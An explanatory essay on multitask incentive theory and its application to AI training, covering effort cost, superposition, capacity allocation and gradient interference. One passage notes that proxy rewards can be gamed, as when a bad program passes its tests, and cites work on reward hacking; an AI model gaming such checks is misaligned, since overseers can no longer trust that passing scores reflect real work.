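# Finite model capacity and interference between tasks as a substitute for effort cost

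## What does effort cost do in the theory of multitask incentives?

The theory of multitask incentives, a branch of contract economics, deals with jobs in which the employer can measure some parts well and others badly or not at all. Its best-known result is that strong pay for the measurable parts can draw work away from the rest. This result has attracted artificial intelligence researchers because AI developers are in a similar position to the employer. They reward what they can score, but also care about a good deal that they cannot. The result does not automatically carry over to AI models, because it relies on effort being costly to the worker, so that work on one task comes at the expense of another. A trained model bears no such cost. If rewarded and unrewarded qualities compete inside a model, there must be another reason. One candidate is the model's limited capacity to store and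 represent information, together with interference, the harm that training on one task does to performance on another. Judging this candidate requires knowing exactly what effort cost contributes to the original theory.

### The model of 1991

Economists call the party who wants work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. The principal is usually an employer and the agent an employee. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works, only imperfect signs of it, and so ties pay to those signs. In models with a single task, the drawback is risk, because the signs depend partly on luck and a cautious agent will want compensation for bearing that risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks. Incentive pay then also affects how the agent divides attention among them.

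Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was the American dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the exam, and thought a fixed wage would be better than a bonus based on such a narrow measure. A model with only one task cannot capture the opponents' view, and Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted one in which it could be correct.

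In that model the agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, t₁, t₂ and so on, at a private cost C(t) that depends on all of them. The principal receives the benefits and observes a noisy signal of each effort. The noise can differ between tasks, and a task whose signal is infinitely noisy can't be measured. Pay is linear, with a fixed salary plus a rate αᵢ for each unit of measured performance on task i. The agent works on each task until the marginal cost of effort equals the rate of pay, or αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ.

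The marginal cost of effort on one task may depend on the agent's effort on other tasks, which links them. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2018), considers two cases. If the cost function splits into a separate part for each task, the principal can set each task's pay rate independently, paying full value for a perfectly measured task and somewhat less for a noisy one. If instead the cross-derivative C₁₂ is positive, time spent on one task raises the marginal cost of time on the other. The principal should then pay less than full value even for the perfectly measured task, because a small cut in that rate loses almost nothing on that task and frees effort for the other. Economists call such tasks substitutes, and call tasks complements when effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on another (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*,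 2026).

Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the pay rates includes the cross-effects of the agent's cost function, C, but not those of the principal's benefit function. The link between tasks that matters for their result is therefore on the agent's side. Most of their article deals with an extreme version of this link, in which effort or attention is homogeneous and C depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂ + … . An hour spent on any task then raises the marginal cost of every other task by the same amount.

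### A worked example

Suppose a worker puts effort t₁ and t₂ into two tasks, at a cost of ½(t₁² + t₂²) + γt₁t₂. The parameter γ, which lies between −1 and 1, determines how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on the other. The employer can measure task 1 and pays b₁ per unit for it. The employer doesn't measure or pay for task 2, but the worker gets satisfaction from it worth b₂ = 0.5 per unit. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*, use this cost function to study how competition for talent leads firms to pay excessive bonuses.

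The worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to make b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − ½(t₁² + t₂²) − γt₁t₂ as large as possible. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives t₁ + γt₂ = b₁ and t₂ + γt₁ = b₂, and solving the pair gives

t₁ = (b₁ − γb₂)/(1 − γ²) and t₂ = (b₂ − γb₁)/(1 − γ²).

Now let the employer double the pay for task 1, from 0.5 to 1.

| γ | t₁ at b₁ = 0.5 | t₂ at b₁ = 0.5 | t₁ at b₁ = 1 | t₂ at b₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
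| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

When γ is 0.5, the raise eliminates the unmeasured work. A unit of task 2 still gives the worker 0.5 in satisfaction, but with t₁ at 1, the first unit now costs γ × 1 = 0.5, which cancels that satisfaction. When γ is zero, the same raise leaves task 2 unchanged, and when γ is below zero, the raise increases it. In general, each extra unit of pay changes t₂ by −γ/(1 − γ²) as long as t₂ is above zero, and the sign of this change depends only on γ. Costly effort is therefore not enough to produce the distortion, since effort is costly in every row of the table but unmeasured work falls only in the first.

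*Job Design, Learning & Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) models the case in the third row. Workers learn from what they do, so performing one task raises their productivity on related ones. For example, a teacher who drills arithmetic may get better at explaining things generally. If this spillover is strong enough, rewarding the measurable task also improves performance on the other.

The employer's best policy also depends on γ. If a unit of task 1 is worth p₁ to the employer and a unit of task 2 is worth p₂, the efficient bonus in Bénabou and Tirole's solution is p₁ − γp₂. Suppose both are worth 1. When γ is zero, the employer should pay the full value, 1, and raising the bonus from 0.5 to 1 increases the joint surplus from 1.00 to 1.125. When γ is 0.5, the efficient bonus is only 0.5, and paying 1 instead cuts the surplus from 0.67 to 0.50. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for a teacher with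 one measurable and one unmeasurable task, applied to this cost function, gives p₁ − γp₂ divided by 1 + rσ²(1 − γ²). The denominator lowers the rate further for a worker with risk aversion r and a measure with noise σ². If the unmeasured task is valuable enough and competes strongly enough with the measured one, the numerator is negative and the employer would want to penalize measured output.

Holmström concludes that there are two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. One is to pay for it directly, however poor the measure. The other is to pay less for whatever competes with it, which lowers the opportunity cost of the hard-to-measure work. The second way works only if γ is above zero, so anyone who uses this theory to recommend weak rewards for an AI model is assuming something equivalent about the model.

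### Why some work must come unpaid

The example assumed that the worker has some taste for the unmeasured task. If b₂ is zero instead, and γ is zero or positive, then t₂ is zero at every positive bonus. Raising the bonus then can't reduce unmeasured work, so the employer gains nothing by keeping the bonus low.

Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that earlier models commonly assumed an agent does nothing without incentive pay. This is harmless with a single task, because what the agent would do without such pay doesn't affect the best contract, but it can matter a great deal with several tasks. They therefore supposed that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit, t̄, and needs incentives only to go beyond it.

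Their example of a home contractor shows the effect of this assumption. The homeowner can measure whether the job is finished on time, but not the contractor's courtesy and attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. On a fixed wage, the contractor supplies t̄ hours of attention and does not mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture. An hour has the same effort cost whichever task it goes to, so even a tiny bonus for punctuality draws all the attention there, and the value of the job falls to zero. A penalty for punctuality fails too, since it drives out the timely work and reduces the total. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk. The proof requires t̄ to be above zero, because if the contractor did nothing without extra pay, a fixed wage would buy nothing either.

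This willingness need not come from intrinsic motivation. Bénabou and Tirole credit the assumption to Holmstrom and Milgrom and call it convenient but inessential for their own main results. They rework their model with both tasks measured, one more noisily than the other, and find the same kind of distortion without intrinsic motivation. The second task needs some return, from any source, that the first task's reward can exceed. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, show that a company may do best to appoint a manager who is biased towards the badly measured goal, since it can then tie pay strongly to profits without distorting the manager's choices. In the worked example, a worker with b₂ = 1 who faces the full bonus of 1 and a γ of 0.5 does 0.67 units of each task, whereas the original worker did 1 unit of the first and none of the second.

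### How training works, and where effort cost would have to enter

Applying these ideas to AI requires some terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose models as networks of simple processing units, arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. The weights and the few other adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters, and a large model has many billions of them.

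Training means adjusting the parameters. The developer first defines a loss, a single number that is high when the model's outputs are bad by some standard and low when they are good. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient and repeats this many times. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size.

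Developers apply the procedure in stages. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model with broad knowledge. For a language model, the loss at this stage is usually the error in predicting the next piece of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on a narrower set of chosen examples, such as radiological images or well-written answers to questions. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of examples. The model produces outputs, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. It is nearly always a proxy reward, a measured quantity that stands in for what the designers want. For example, a bad program may pass its tests, and people may prefer a false answer.

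The worker maximizes pay minus C(t), whereas gradient descent lowers a loss that contains no term corresponding to C. If the loss rewards two qualities and some change to the parameters would improve both, gradient descent makes that change, and improving the first quality adds no effort cost to improving the second. Careful work also takes a model no more effort than careless work in any sense that affects training. A standard network does much the same arithmetic for each word it produces, whether the word is right or wrong. Longer answers take more computation, but the developer pays for it. Whether a model could feel anything does not matter here, because a burden that never enters the loss cannot change the gradient, and so cannot change what the model learns.

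Developers often add a cost to the loss, however, by penalizing long answers or large parameters. Such a term has the mathematical form of C and may well make tasks compete. But the developer can weaken or remove it, whereas an employer cannot stop staff from tiring.

Some economic models of AI assign effort costs to the machine. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) gives an AI agent a hidden effort level e with a quadratic cost, ½cₑe², as a modelling device, and disclaims any view that such agents have needs or feelings. In an experiment of 240 runs, with two language models and 60 tasks, Su found that wording about incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy for allocating computing resources to each task raised success on the hardest family of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent. An experiment of that size could miss a small effect of wording, and this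 one tested models in use, not in training. Still, the results are what one would expect if these systems are limited by resources rather than reluctance.

### What a substitute would have to do

The theory can therefore do without effort cost if something else serves the same function. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) already replaces effort cost with a finite budget of resources. Three tests determine whether a particular resource can serve as the substitute.

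More of one task must mean less of another, so γ must be above zero. A finite resource does not guarantee this, because two tasks may draw on the same knowledge. In that case, learning one is partly learning the other, and the third row of the table applies.

The division of the resource must also respond to reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remarks on job design show how tasks can compete for a resource without meeting this condition. Suppose a school assigns basic skills to one teacher and higher-order thinking to another, at different times of the day. The two subjects still compete for the school's hours, but the timetable fixes their shares, so a bonus for basic skills cannot take time from higher-order thinking. In a model, likewise, reward must be able to shift the resource from one use to another.

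Finally, the limit must bind in practice. Effort cost meets this condition almost by construction, because a worker under incentive pay adds effort until its marginal cost equals its marginal reward, however large the bonus. A fixed budget, by contrast, resembles a cost function that is zero up to some total and infinite beyond it. It creates a tradeoff only when its shadow price, the value of one more unit of the resource, is positive. If performance on every task levels off before the budget runs out, the shadow price is zero, and a stronger reward for task 1 takes nothing from task 2. Model size therefore matters, because a limit that binds in a small network may not bind in a larger one.

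A resource that passes all three tests can produce displacement, in which a quality declines because a rewarded one has taken a resource that both need. The fall of t₂ from 0.33 to 0 is an example. A quality can also be missing because no reward ever attached to it, so it never developed, however plentiful the resources. This is neglect. The two can look the same from outside, since t₂ is zero in both, but only displacement is reversed when the tasks stop competing. If the bonus stays at 1 and γ falls from 0.5 to 0, the unmeasured work rises from 0 to 0.5 when b₂ is 0.5, but stays at 0 when b₂ is 0.

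The closest counterpart in a model to a worker's willingness to make an effort without being paid for it is what the model learned in pretraining. But a worker's satisfaction continues to motivate the unmeasured task even as the bonus draws effort away from it, whereas pretraining has normally ended by the time reinforcement learning begins. If the base model has a quality that the reward ignores, that quality survives only if no later update overwrites it.

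Poor measures also cause a problem known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the principal's real objective will in general give imperfect incentives, even to an agent who does not mind risk. In Holmström's simplest version, a score counts real work and manipulation equally, x = e₁ + e₂, but the principal values only e₁. If the costs are quadratic and entirely separate (γ = 0), an agent paid at rate α supplies α units of each, so stronger pay increases both. Holmström's real-world example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, but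 it paid $185 million in penalties and lost far more through damage to its reputation. The managers' effort was a trivial part of that harm, which did not depend on any competition between tasks.

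## How does a network divide limited capacity among the things it represents?

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, one per unit, so a layer with D units represents each input as a point in a D-dimensional space. D, the layer's width, limits how many things the layer can keep separate and is therefore one measure of the network's capacity.

### Features, directions and superposition

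A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's possible outputs. A feature i with strength xᵢ adds xᵢ times its direction wᵢ, so the layer's output is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … . Later layers can read a feature's strength by measuring how far the output lies along that feature's direction. If two features' directions are perpendicular, changing the strength of one doesn't change the reading for the other, but if the directions overlap, it does, which is a form of interference.

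A D-dimensional space has room for only D mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more features than that by giving them directions that partly overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a small network trained to compress many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. The last step of the reconstruction replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. When only the first is present, it produces a negative value for the second, which the last step sets to zero. The network can therefore reconstruct both features accurately as long as they do not occur together.

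If two features are each present independently with a small probability p, both are present in only p² of cases. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use this to show that superposition is beneficial when features are sparse, meaning rarely present. Adding a feature in the direction opposite an existing one removes an error of order p and creates one of order p². *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that two features that never occur together do not interfere, however much their directions overlap.

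For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that single units often respond to several unrelated things, but that this alone does not show that superposition is the cause.

### The shadow price of capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature occupies. They define the capacity of feature i (Cᵢ, unrelated to the worker's cost function) as

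Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ·wⱼ is the dot product of two directions, which is zero when they are perpendicular. The sum runs over all features, including i itself. Cᵢ is 1 when no other direction overlaps with wᵢ, and 0 by convention when the network does not represent the feature. Two equally strong features pointing in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, and three spread evenly around a plane have 2/3 each. The capacities in a layer never add up to more than D. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, caution that this quantity is purely geometric. It does not determine how accurately the network can recover a feature, or whether later layers use it.

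Training lowers the loss L, so the best division of capacity is the one with the lowest loss. Let the marginal value of feature i be −∂L/∂Cᵢ, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gains capacity. If feature 1 has a higher marginal value than feature 2, then moving a little capacity from 2 to 1 lowers the loss. At the best division no such move helps, so every partly represented feature has the same marginal value, μ:

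−∂L/∂Cᵢ = μ whenever 0 < Cᵢ < 1.

μ is the rate at which the loss would fall if the layer had more capacity. A feature's marginal value can exceed μ only if the feature already has a full dimension, and can be below μ only if it has no capacity. This holds as long as extra capacity never raises the loss and some arrangement of directions exists for every possible division of capacity.

The worker's first-order condition, that the rate of pay equals the marginal cost of effort, has the same form. In both cases, a higher reward for one use raises the marginal cost of the resource for the others. But effort is costly to the worker even when there is only one task, whereas μ is purely an opportunity cost. It is the improvement the same capacity would have brought elsewhere, and it is zero if the capacity has no other use.

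### A worked example

Scherlis and colleagues solve this problem exactly for a small network that has to compute y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … . The importance vᵢ is how strongly the right answer depends on feature i. The network squares the output of each of its D units and adds up the results, together with a constant. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

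where nᵢ = wᵢ·wᵢ is the weight that the network gives to feature i. The first sum penalizes wrong weights. The second penalizes interference, because overlapping directions make the output depend on products such as x₁x₂, which the right answer does not contain. The number k is the kurtosis, here the average of xᵢ⁴. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a feature that is usually absent. The example uses k = 13, which fits a feature that is present in about 14 per cent of inputs, with its strengths spread evenly over a range.

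In terms of capacity, the interference term is 2 Σ nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1), so the marginal value of feature i is 2(nᵢ/Cᵢ)². Partly represented features must therefore share a common ratio nᵢ/Cᵢ, which Scherlis and colleagues call λ, and the shadow price μ is 2λ². Combining this with the condition for the best weights gives

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)/(k − 3)]·vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3), or Cᵢ = 1.2·vᵢ/λ − 0.2 when k = 13,

with any result below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. λ takes the value that makes the capacities add up to D.

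Suppose there are two features and one dimension. If both features have an importance of 1, then 2.4/λ − 0.4 = 1, so λ is 1.71 and each feature gets a capacity of 0.5. The loss is 3.4, compared with 12 if the network represented one feature perfectly and ignored the other. Now suppose the importance of the first feature rises while that of the second stays at 1.

| Importance of feature 1 | λ | C₁ | C₂ | Shadow price, 2λ² | C₂ if D = 2 |
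|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 13.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.29 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 36.7 | 1 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 72.0 | 1 |

With one dimension, the second feature disappears even though the right answer depends on it as much as before. This displacement follows the same pattern as the unmeasured work in the worker's case. Reducing the first feature's importance from 6 to 1 would bring the second back to 0.5. Holmström's advice to pay less for competing work would apply to a network under these conditions.

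With two dimensions, each of the two features gets its own dimension, however important the first feature is, and the loss is zero. A third dimension would not reduce the loss, so the shadow price of additional capacity is zero.

But if the second feature has an importance of zero, the formula gives −0.2, which becomes 0, whether D is 1, 2 or 2,000. This is neglect, and unlike displacement, it remains when capacity is added.

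In a layer with many features, one feature can take only a little capacity from each of the others, because no feature can take more than one dimension. With 100 equally important features and 50 dimensions, each feature gets 0.5. However important one of them becomes, it can take at most a full dimension, which leaves 49 for the other 99, or 0.495 each. If instead the importance of 50 features rises to 6, the calculation is the same as for two features in one dimension, and the other 50 get nothing. A reward that strengthens a few features in a wide layer should therefore do little harm to the rest, even when capacity is scarce, but a reward that strengthens a large share of them can do a great deal of harm.

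The gradual decline in the table also depends on sparsity. When k is 3 or less, as with features that are present most of the time, the best division gives each of the D most important features its own dimension and gives the rest none. With two features and one dimension, the second feature is then dropped as soon as the first becomes slightly more important. The division also depends on the loss function. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which a network with 50 units had to compute a simple function of each of 100 features. When trained on squared error, the network computed the function for half the features and ignored the others. When trained on higher powers of the error, which penalize large errors more heavily, it spread its errors almost evenly. Developers could therefore reduce how often a network drops features entirely by changing the loss function, without adding capacity.

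### How overlap falls as layers widen

If the superposition hypothesis is right, language models have far more features than dimensions, so they never become large enough to give every feature its own dimension. How displacement changes as they grow then depends on how much harm the remaining overlap between features does.

Guo and colleagues find that a layer can give every feature a direction even when its width is far below the number of features. They use the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are present on average. A narrow layer leaves some features practically unrepresented, even though all are equally common. As the layer widens, more features gain a direction, until at a critical width all of them have one. Leaving a feature out adds the same error at any width, while the interference from including it falls with width,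 so beyond some width it is better to include every feature. The critical width grows in proportion to E·log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number present. Here it is about 265 times an unknown constant of order one. If some features are rarer than others, the rarest are the last to gain a direction, and the critical width is larger.

Features still interfere above the critical width. When a great many directions share D dimensions, the average squared overlap between them (the squared cosine of the angle) cannot be much less than 1/D, and random directions come close to that minimum. The typical cosine is about 0.03 at a width of 1,000 and 0.016 at a width of 4,000.

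In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for this pattern in toy networks and real language models. They controlled superposition in the toy networks through weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the parameters at every step. Under strong weight decay, the networks represented only about as many features as they had dimensions, and these tended to be the most common features. When Liu and colleagues reversed the rule to keep directions from shrinking, the networks represented all the features, and the loss fell roughly as 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions, for a wide range of feature frequencies. Weight decay is a penalty that developers choose to add to training, and in these networks it determined whether rare features were represented at all.

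In real models, Liu and colleagues examined the output head, the matrix that converts the final layer's output into a score for each token (a word or part of a word). They covered four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and found that the mean squared overlap between features fell roughly as 1/D. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as D to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis leaves out the middle layers, where more abstract features would be, and does not prove that overlap causes the decline in loss.

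If overlap adds a term c/D to the loss, one more dimension reduces the loss by about c/D². Doubling the width D then halves the loss from overlap and cuts the benefit of adding another dimension to a quarter. In a real model, unlike in the two-feature example, that benefit would approach zero but never reach it.

### A test in a language model

Sarkar and Deka (2026) tested the idea of a critical width in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*. They used distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Their teacher was Pythia-410M, whose layers are 1,024 units wide. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that separates a layer's activity into individual features, to count about 28,700 features in a middle layer. On average, each was present less than 1 per cent of the time. They estimated that a dimension can hold about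 27 such features, which gives a critical width of 1,065. A student only 128 units wide should therefore keep the 3,400 or so most important features and lose more than 25,000.

Students with widths of 128, 256, 512, 768 and 1,024 ended training with losses of 1.32, 1.01, 0.73, 0.65 and 0.59. A straight-line fit between predicted and observed losses accounts for 99 per cent of the variation, but this is modest evidence because the fit has two constants and only five points. The widest student had room for an exact copy of the teacher, so its remaining loss must come from incomplete training.

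Sarkar and Deka also trained simple classifiers on the activity of a middle layer to detect six broad properties of a text, such as whether it was in French, concerned medicine or contained computer code. Their accuracy differed by only 1.3 percentage points on average between the teacher and the narrowest student. Sarkar and Deka infer that narrow students lose thousands of fine distinctions and keep the broad concepts, but they did not check which individual features disappeared. The experiment supports the claim that width is scarce in a small language model. Because it defined importance by how strongly a feature is active in ordinary text, it does not show that a reward can move capacity from one quality to another.

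### What the toy models leave out

The toy models have one compressed layer, whereas a language model has dozens of layers in sequence. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) splits a language model's loss into terms that fall with training time, width and depth, plus a constant. For models that make the best use of a given amount of compute, its formula attributes half of the reducible loss to limited training, a third to limited width and a sixth to limited depth. Liu and Gore offer this as a hypothesis, and rival theories explain the same curves by the frequencies of different skills in the data. In Liu and Gore's account, the best shape keeps width and depth in proportion. Since the number of parameters grows as depth times the square of width, halving the overlap then takes about eight times as many parameters. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues,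 2026) reports that in small language models of up to 50 million parameters, the best depth grew roughly as the 0.46 power of the parameter count. Width would then grow even more slowly with parameter count than it does when width and depth stay in proportion.

Computing with features also takes more capacity than storing them. Shi and colleagues report that the number of sparse yes-or-no features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. But if a network must be able to carry out any task in a certain family of logical tasks, the number of outputs it can compute grows no faster than about the square of the width, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A network may therefore run short of parameters while it still has plenty of directions available for storing features.

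Treating features as independent is another simplification. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained reconstruction networks on the 10,000 most common words in a collection of encyclopedia text, excluding function words. Words that tend to appear together had overlapping directions, which improved reconstruction. For example, the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models also align related features instead of keeping them as far apart as possible. Strengthening one such feature can improve another, as in the worker's case with γ below zero. Rewarding a quality is therefore most likely to displace unrelated ones.

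The allocation rule describes how capacity is divided at the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. Shi and colleagues cite work in which networks were wide enough to give every feature its own direction, but random starting values put several features on the same unit and training kept them there. Features can therefore continue to share a unit even when more capacity would not lower the minimum loss.

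Finally, the toy networks are trained from scratch rather than from a pretrained model. Suppose the two-dimensional network in the worked example has learned both features, and a second stage of training then rewards only the first. If the second feature still occurs in the inputs but no longer affects the right answer, any weight on it adds 12n₂² to the loss, and gradient descent removes it. If the second feature never occurs in the new inputs, x₂ is always zero, so its direction doesn't affect the output and its gradient is zero. The direction then stays the same unless weight decay shrinks it. The rule that an unrewarded feature gets no capacity therefore does not apply to pretrained abilities that the new training does not involve.

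## When does training on one task harm another?

When tasks share a network, a training step for one task moves parameters that another relies on. That step can harm the other task even if the network has plenty of capacity. The allocation rule for capacity doesn't account for this harm because it describes only the best end point of training.

### The effect of a single step

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B at the current parameters θ. A step of size η on task A alone moves the parameters to θ − ηg_A. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the movement, so B's loss changes by about

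−η(g_A·g_B).

Training on A lowers B's loss if the dot product of their gradients is positive and raises it if the product is negative, when the gradients conflict. A's loss changes by −η|g_A|², so it falls unless g_A is zero.

If a network with two parameters has loss gradients g_A = (1, 0) on task A and g_B = (−0.6, 0.8) on task B, their dot product is −0.6. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one gradient step on A lowers A's loss by about 0.1 and, because the dot product is negative, raises B's by about 0.06.

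The sign of the product has the same role here as the sign of γ in the worker's cost function. But γ is fixed, while the product depends on θ and can change sign during training.

If training rewards both tasks, with weights w_A and w_B, B's loss changes by −η(w_A g_A·g_B + w_B|g_B|²). The second term lowers B's loss, which offsets some or all of the harm from a conflict with A. With both weights at 1, the gradients in the example add up to (0.4, 0.8), and both losses fall by 0.04 despite the conflict. If B is a quality that training doesn't reward, w_B is zero and the second term disappears, so any conflict with A raises B's loss.

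*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to two measures of a single skill. Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the gradient of pass@8 on that problem is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by 8(1 − p)⁷. This factor is never negative, so the two gradients never point in opposite directions on a single problem. But the factor is about 3.8 when p = 0.1 and less than one millionth when p = 0.9. Training on pass@8 therefore gives almost all the weight to hard problems, and if progress on those lowers success on the easy ones, average pass@1 can fall.

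In five training runs of a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding pass@8 (solving a problem in at least one of eight attempts) raised pass@8 from 83.8 to 85.5 per cent but lowered pass@1 from 70.1 to 67.7 per cent. The cosine between the gradients for the two measures fell from +0.03 to −0.25, so changing the reward was enough to create a conflict between them.

### Gradient surgery

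Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing conflicts directly. When g_A·g_B is negative, their method, PCGrad, replaces g_A with

g_A − (g_A·g_B / |g_B|²) g_B,

which takes out the part of g_A that points against g_B. In the example this gives (0.64, 0.48), whose product with g_B is zero. To first order, a step on A now leaves B unharmed, but it lowers A's loss by only 0.064 instead of 0.1.

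In joint training, PCGrad does this to both gradients and adds the results. The table compares PCGrad with plain addition, first for the gradients above and then with g_A five times as long.

| g_A | Method | Combined gradient | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| (1, 0) | PCGrad | (0.64, 1.28) | −0.064 | −0.064 |
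| (5, 0) | Plain sum | (4.4, 0.8) | −2.2 | +0.20 |
| (5, 0) | PCGrad | (3.2, 3.2) | −1.6 | −0.064 |

When the gradients have equal length, PCGrad only lengthens the step, by a factor of 1.6, but with unequal gradients it turns a loss for B into a gain. Its combined gradient in the last row is 1.12g_A + 4g_B, so a developer could get a step in the same direction by giving B about 3.6 times the weight of A. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad in general amounts to changing the tasks' weights at every step, with some randomness if there are more than two tasks.

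Yu and colleagues thought conflict between gradients was harmful only when one gradient was also much longer than the other and the loss had high curvature, meaning that the gradient changes quickly along the step. The first-order formula then overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the damage to the other. They illustrated this with two tasks whose losses form curved valleys in a space of two parameters. A standard optimizer got stuck in one valley, while PCGrad reached the place where the valleys meet.

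They also trained a simulated robot arm on sets of 10 and 50 tasks, such as reaching for a point or pressing a button. With PCGrad, a single network learned all 10 tasks in the first set and about 70 per cent of the 50 in the second. With ordinary joint training, it learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set.

### Three causes that look alike

A benchmark can show negative transfer, where a jointly trained network does worse on a task than a network trained on that task alone, but not what caused it. There are at least three possible causes, and adding capacity reliably fixes only one. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) similarly separates model capacity, the relationship between the tasks' data, and how the network is trained.

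One cause is too little capacity. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses linear networks in which several tasks share one layer and each has its own output. Suppose the best predictors for two tasks are perpendicular and equally strong. A shared layer with one unit can represent only one direction. If that direction is at an angle φ from the first predictor, it captures a share cos²φ of the first task and sin²φ of the second. The shares always add up to 1, like the capacities of two features in one dimension, so capturing more of one task means capturing less of the other. Adding a second unit removes this tradeoff, as it does for the two features.

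The Pareto front is the set of results where no change to the parameters can improve one task without worsening another. When the layer has fewer units than there are tasks, the tasks trade off against each other along this front. When it has at least as many, Hu and colleagues show that the front shrinks to a single point, where every task does as well as it can, and that any positive weighting of the tasks leads there. The same holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough, and in both cases the shadow price of capacity is zero.

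A second cause is an unlucky or unbalanced training path. The network has room for a solution that suits both tasks, but training doesn't reach it, as in the example of the two valleys. Extra capacity may make such a solution easier to find, but it doesn't correct the imbalance. Changing the step size, the order of the data or the task weights may improve both tasks without adding parameters. If the network were already on the Pareto front, no such change could improve both.

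The third cause is contradictory targets. Suppose the target for the same input is 1 in task A and 0 in task B, and both tasks use squared error with equal weights. The combined loss is lowest at an output of 0.5, where the loss on each task is 0.25. A network of any size gives the same output for the same input, so more capacity cannot help unless the input identifies the task. PCGrad can't help either. For any output between 0 and 1, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so its projection removes both and the output stays at its current value.

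Training on one task can also harm another when their data differ. *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) tested a wider network on the pair of tasks with the strongest negative transfer for one target task. The transfer stayed negative, which fits the explanation that the two tasks' data differ in structure, but the test covered only one pair.

More capacity can also remove the benefits of shared training. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that a very large shared module can memorize each task separately, so the tasks neither interfere with nor help each other. In that case, more capacity moves γ towards zero, whether it starts positive or negative.

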